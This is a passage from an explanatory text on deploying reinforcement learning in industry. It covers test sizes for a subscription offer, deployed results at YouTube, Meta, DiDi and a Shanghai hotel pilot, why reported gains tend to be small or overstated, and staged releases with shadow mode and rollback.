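With p_1 = 0.02 and p_2 = 0.04, the required group size is about 1,140, and one month of offers to a group of that size loses about $9,450 in value. Detecting churn at the break-even rate of 2.75% would take about 6,500 per group. The service should use the larger size if it doesn't yet know how harmful the offer is.

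Measuring lifetime value directly would require fewer subscribers. One subscriber's discounted return has a standard deviation of $468 under Hold and $402 under Send, so about 110 subscribers per group would be enough to detect the $167.1 difference. But the service would have to wait years for most of them to leave. A surrogate shortens the wait if its assumptions hold.

Detecting smaller improvements takes far larger tests because halving the effect quadruples the required sample size. Detecting a 1% improvement on Hold would take about 76,000 subscribers per group, and detecting 0.17% would take about 2.6 million.

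In long tests, the service must average over everyone it originally assigned, because counting only the subscribers who remain would favour Send.

### What deployed systems gained

YouTube used importance weights to train one of the systems that select candidate videos for its recommendations. The logs overrepresent videos that earlier policies were more likely to choose, so YouTube multiplied each update by the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the old policies' probability. According to Rawat, adding this correction raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53% but didn't significantly change watch time.

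A further change, the *top-K correction*, accounts for the fact that YouTube shows several videos at once. If the policy draws K times and gives a video probability p, the video appears with probability 1 − (1−p)^K. The rate at which this increases with p is

K(1 − p)^(K−1)

and the trainer multiplies each update by this amount. With K = 16, the multiplier is 16 for a very unlikely video but only 0.56 at p = 0.2, when the video already has a 97% chance of appearing. Training then shifts its effort to other good videos. Watch time rose by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%.

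Those gains depended on controlling the noise in the weights. YouTube caps each ratio at e³ (about 20), which introduces some bias. Raising the cap to e⁵ (about 148) reduced watch time by 0.52%. YouTube's updates use only the ratio for the current action. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies ratios over several steps, which corrects for more of the difference between policies but generally adds variance.

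A company can use reinforcement learning without replacing the system it trusts, as Meta did with its bidding formula. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, tuned a couple of dozen numbers in the existing formula. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% to live bids for two weeks and logged about 200,000 week-long campaigns. The noise reduced performance by about 0.5% on the small share of traffic that received it, close to the largest loss Meta would accept. They then trained offline with an algorithm that penalises high value estimates for bids unlike those in the logs, and released only the new numbers, not the neural networks used to find them.

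Meta ran two A/B tests, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion impressions. Before launch, the new numbers raised the main performance metric by 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%). After launch, a *back-test* compared the new numbers with the old ones again and showed a gain of 0.16% (0.03% to 0.27%). The launch decision didn't depend on the back-test, so selection can't have inflated its result. Revenue rose significantly in both tests. The metric is a proxy for the value of the impressions that advertisers win.

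At the ride-hailing company DiDi, a learned value function estimates how much a driver can expect to earn later from each location. The existing matching algorithm adds that estimate to the value of the current trip when it assigns drivers, so a short trip to a busy area can beat a longer one to a quiet area. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports a two-week test in five cities, in which the old and new methods alternated every three hours:

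| City | Matching calls in the test | Change in drivers' income |
|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 million | +1.977% |
| II | 6.08 million | +1.255% |
| IV | 1.04 million | +0.279% |
| V | 0.47 million | −0.739% |
| VI | 0.19 million | +0.145% |

The average weighted by calls is +1.342%, but the simple average across cities is +0.58%. The share of requests that ended in completed trips also fell in the two smallest cities. One suggested explanation is that sending the nearest driver is already close to optimal when there are few drivers and riders. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the cities, so the smaller effects could be noise.

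After DiDi introduced the method throughout one city, a comparison combining synthetic control with difference-in-differences estimated a gain of about 5.3%. The paper attributes part of the difference between this estimate and the earlier alternating test's result to carry-over between periods. The alternating test is the better guide to the size of the effect, because the 5.3% is for an undisclosed mixture of metrics in one city over a short time, and seasonal changes may also have contributed to it, as the launch was in late December.

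The largest gain comes from the smallest test, a 2015 pilot at five budget hotels in Shanghai that Rawat describes. A learned policy chose the average discount, and a conventional optimiser used that discount to allocate rooms among booking channels. Revenue per available room rose by 11.80% (p = 0.009) relative to synthetic controls drawn from 271 other hotels in the city. Neither the rise in room rates nor the rise in occupancy was statistically significant on its own.

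The company chose the five hotels at random from ten candidates, which strengthens the result. But the effects at individual hotels varied widely, with one gaining 20.81%, so another five hotels could give quite a different average. The result also concerns revenue, not profit, and if the pilot hotels attracted guests from the chain's other hotels nearby, the chain gained less than the pilot's results suggest.

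### Why most gains are small, and which ones appear in print

Rawat finds that gains over established systems are typically about 1% or 2%. This may be partly because the existing system already captures most of the available value. If the best possible policy for the subscription service is worth $755 per subscriber and the existing one earns $740, perfect training adds only 2%.

Companies also tend to limit what the learned policy controls. Meta's bidder could only change the numbers in an existing formula, and its training discouraged large departures from past bids. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the system learns settings for each campaign's controller. This limits both the damage a bad policy can do and the possible gain, though even a small percentage gain can be worth a lot on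 a platform with billions of transactions.

Larger reported gains can partly reflect higher spending or a weak comparison. *HOBA* (2026) reports that learned bidding raised conversion value by 8.1% in a one-week test on 4,982 advertising campaigns. The campaigns also spent 97.8% of their budgets instead of 94.2%, so if the budgets were equal, value per dollar rose by only about 4%. Liu (2022) reports that learned coupon targeting in livestream shopping raised revenue by twice as much as static targeting policies did, but static targeting is probably easier to beat than a system that already adapts to each customer.

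Published results are also a biased sample. Suppose many companies test policies that truly improve a metric by 0.5%, each with a standard error of 0.5%, and publish only statistically significant improvements. About 17% of the tests would be published, and their average reported gain would be 1.25%, two and a half times the true gain. Companies also have little reason to describe policies that failed before reaching a live test. A firm planning its first system should therefore not treat the average published gain as a forecast.

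### Releasing the policy

A release can begin in *shadow mode*, in which the new policy receives live inputs and records what it would do while the old one keeps making the decisions. This catches missing data, slow responses and extreme actions without affecting anyone, but it can't show how customers would react to the new policy's actions.

The firm can then release the policy to a small random group and expand in stages. For the subscription service, the 1,140-person test is a sensible first stage, with a rule set in advance to stop the release if churn exceeds the break-even rate by more than chance would explain. The rule has to account for repeated checks. A team that checks its results five times and stops at the first difference with p < 0.05 will get a false positive about 14% of the time, rather than 5%. Safety checks can run continuously if the team sets stricter thresholds.

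Throughout the release, the old policy should remain ready to take over. Korenkevych and colleagues say that at Meta's scale even a slightly worse bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours, which leaves no time to retrain. Because their release changed only a list of numbers, they could undo it by restoring the old list. Switching back repairs less of the damage when a policy has lasting effects, since returning to Hold doesn't bring back subscribers who have already left.

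Each release also provides a check on the firm's own forecasts:

| Release | Gain in simulation | Gain in the live test |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's bidder | above 0.5% | 0.17% |
| DiDi, City I, drivers' income | 4.28% | 1.98% |
| DiDi, City II, drivers' income | 1.36% | 1.26% |

The comparisons aren't exact, because Meta's live metric differed from its simulated reward and DiDi tested a limited version of its algorithm. But a firm that records the predicted and actual gains from each release can correct its next forecast. If past releases delivered about a third of the predicted gain, it should expect 0.2% from a policy with a predicted gain of 0.6%, and plan a live test nine times as large as the prediction would require.

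Recording the predictions behind the total also helps. If the service forecast churn of 2.4% and revenue of $25, and observes churn of 4% and revenue of $25, it knows to fix the simulator's churn prediction. A discrepancy that grows over several months suggests that customers are changing or adapting to the policy. The live policy should keep randomising a few low-risk actions and recording their probabilities, to supply data for the repeated cycles of analysis and redesign that Gazi and colleagues recommend.
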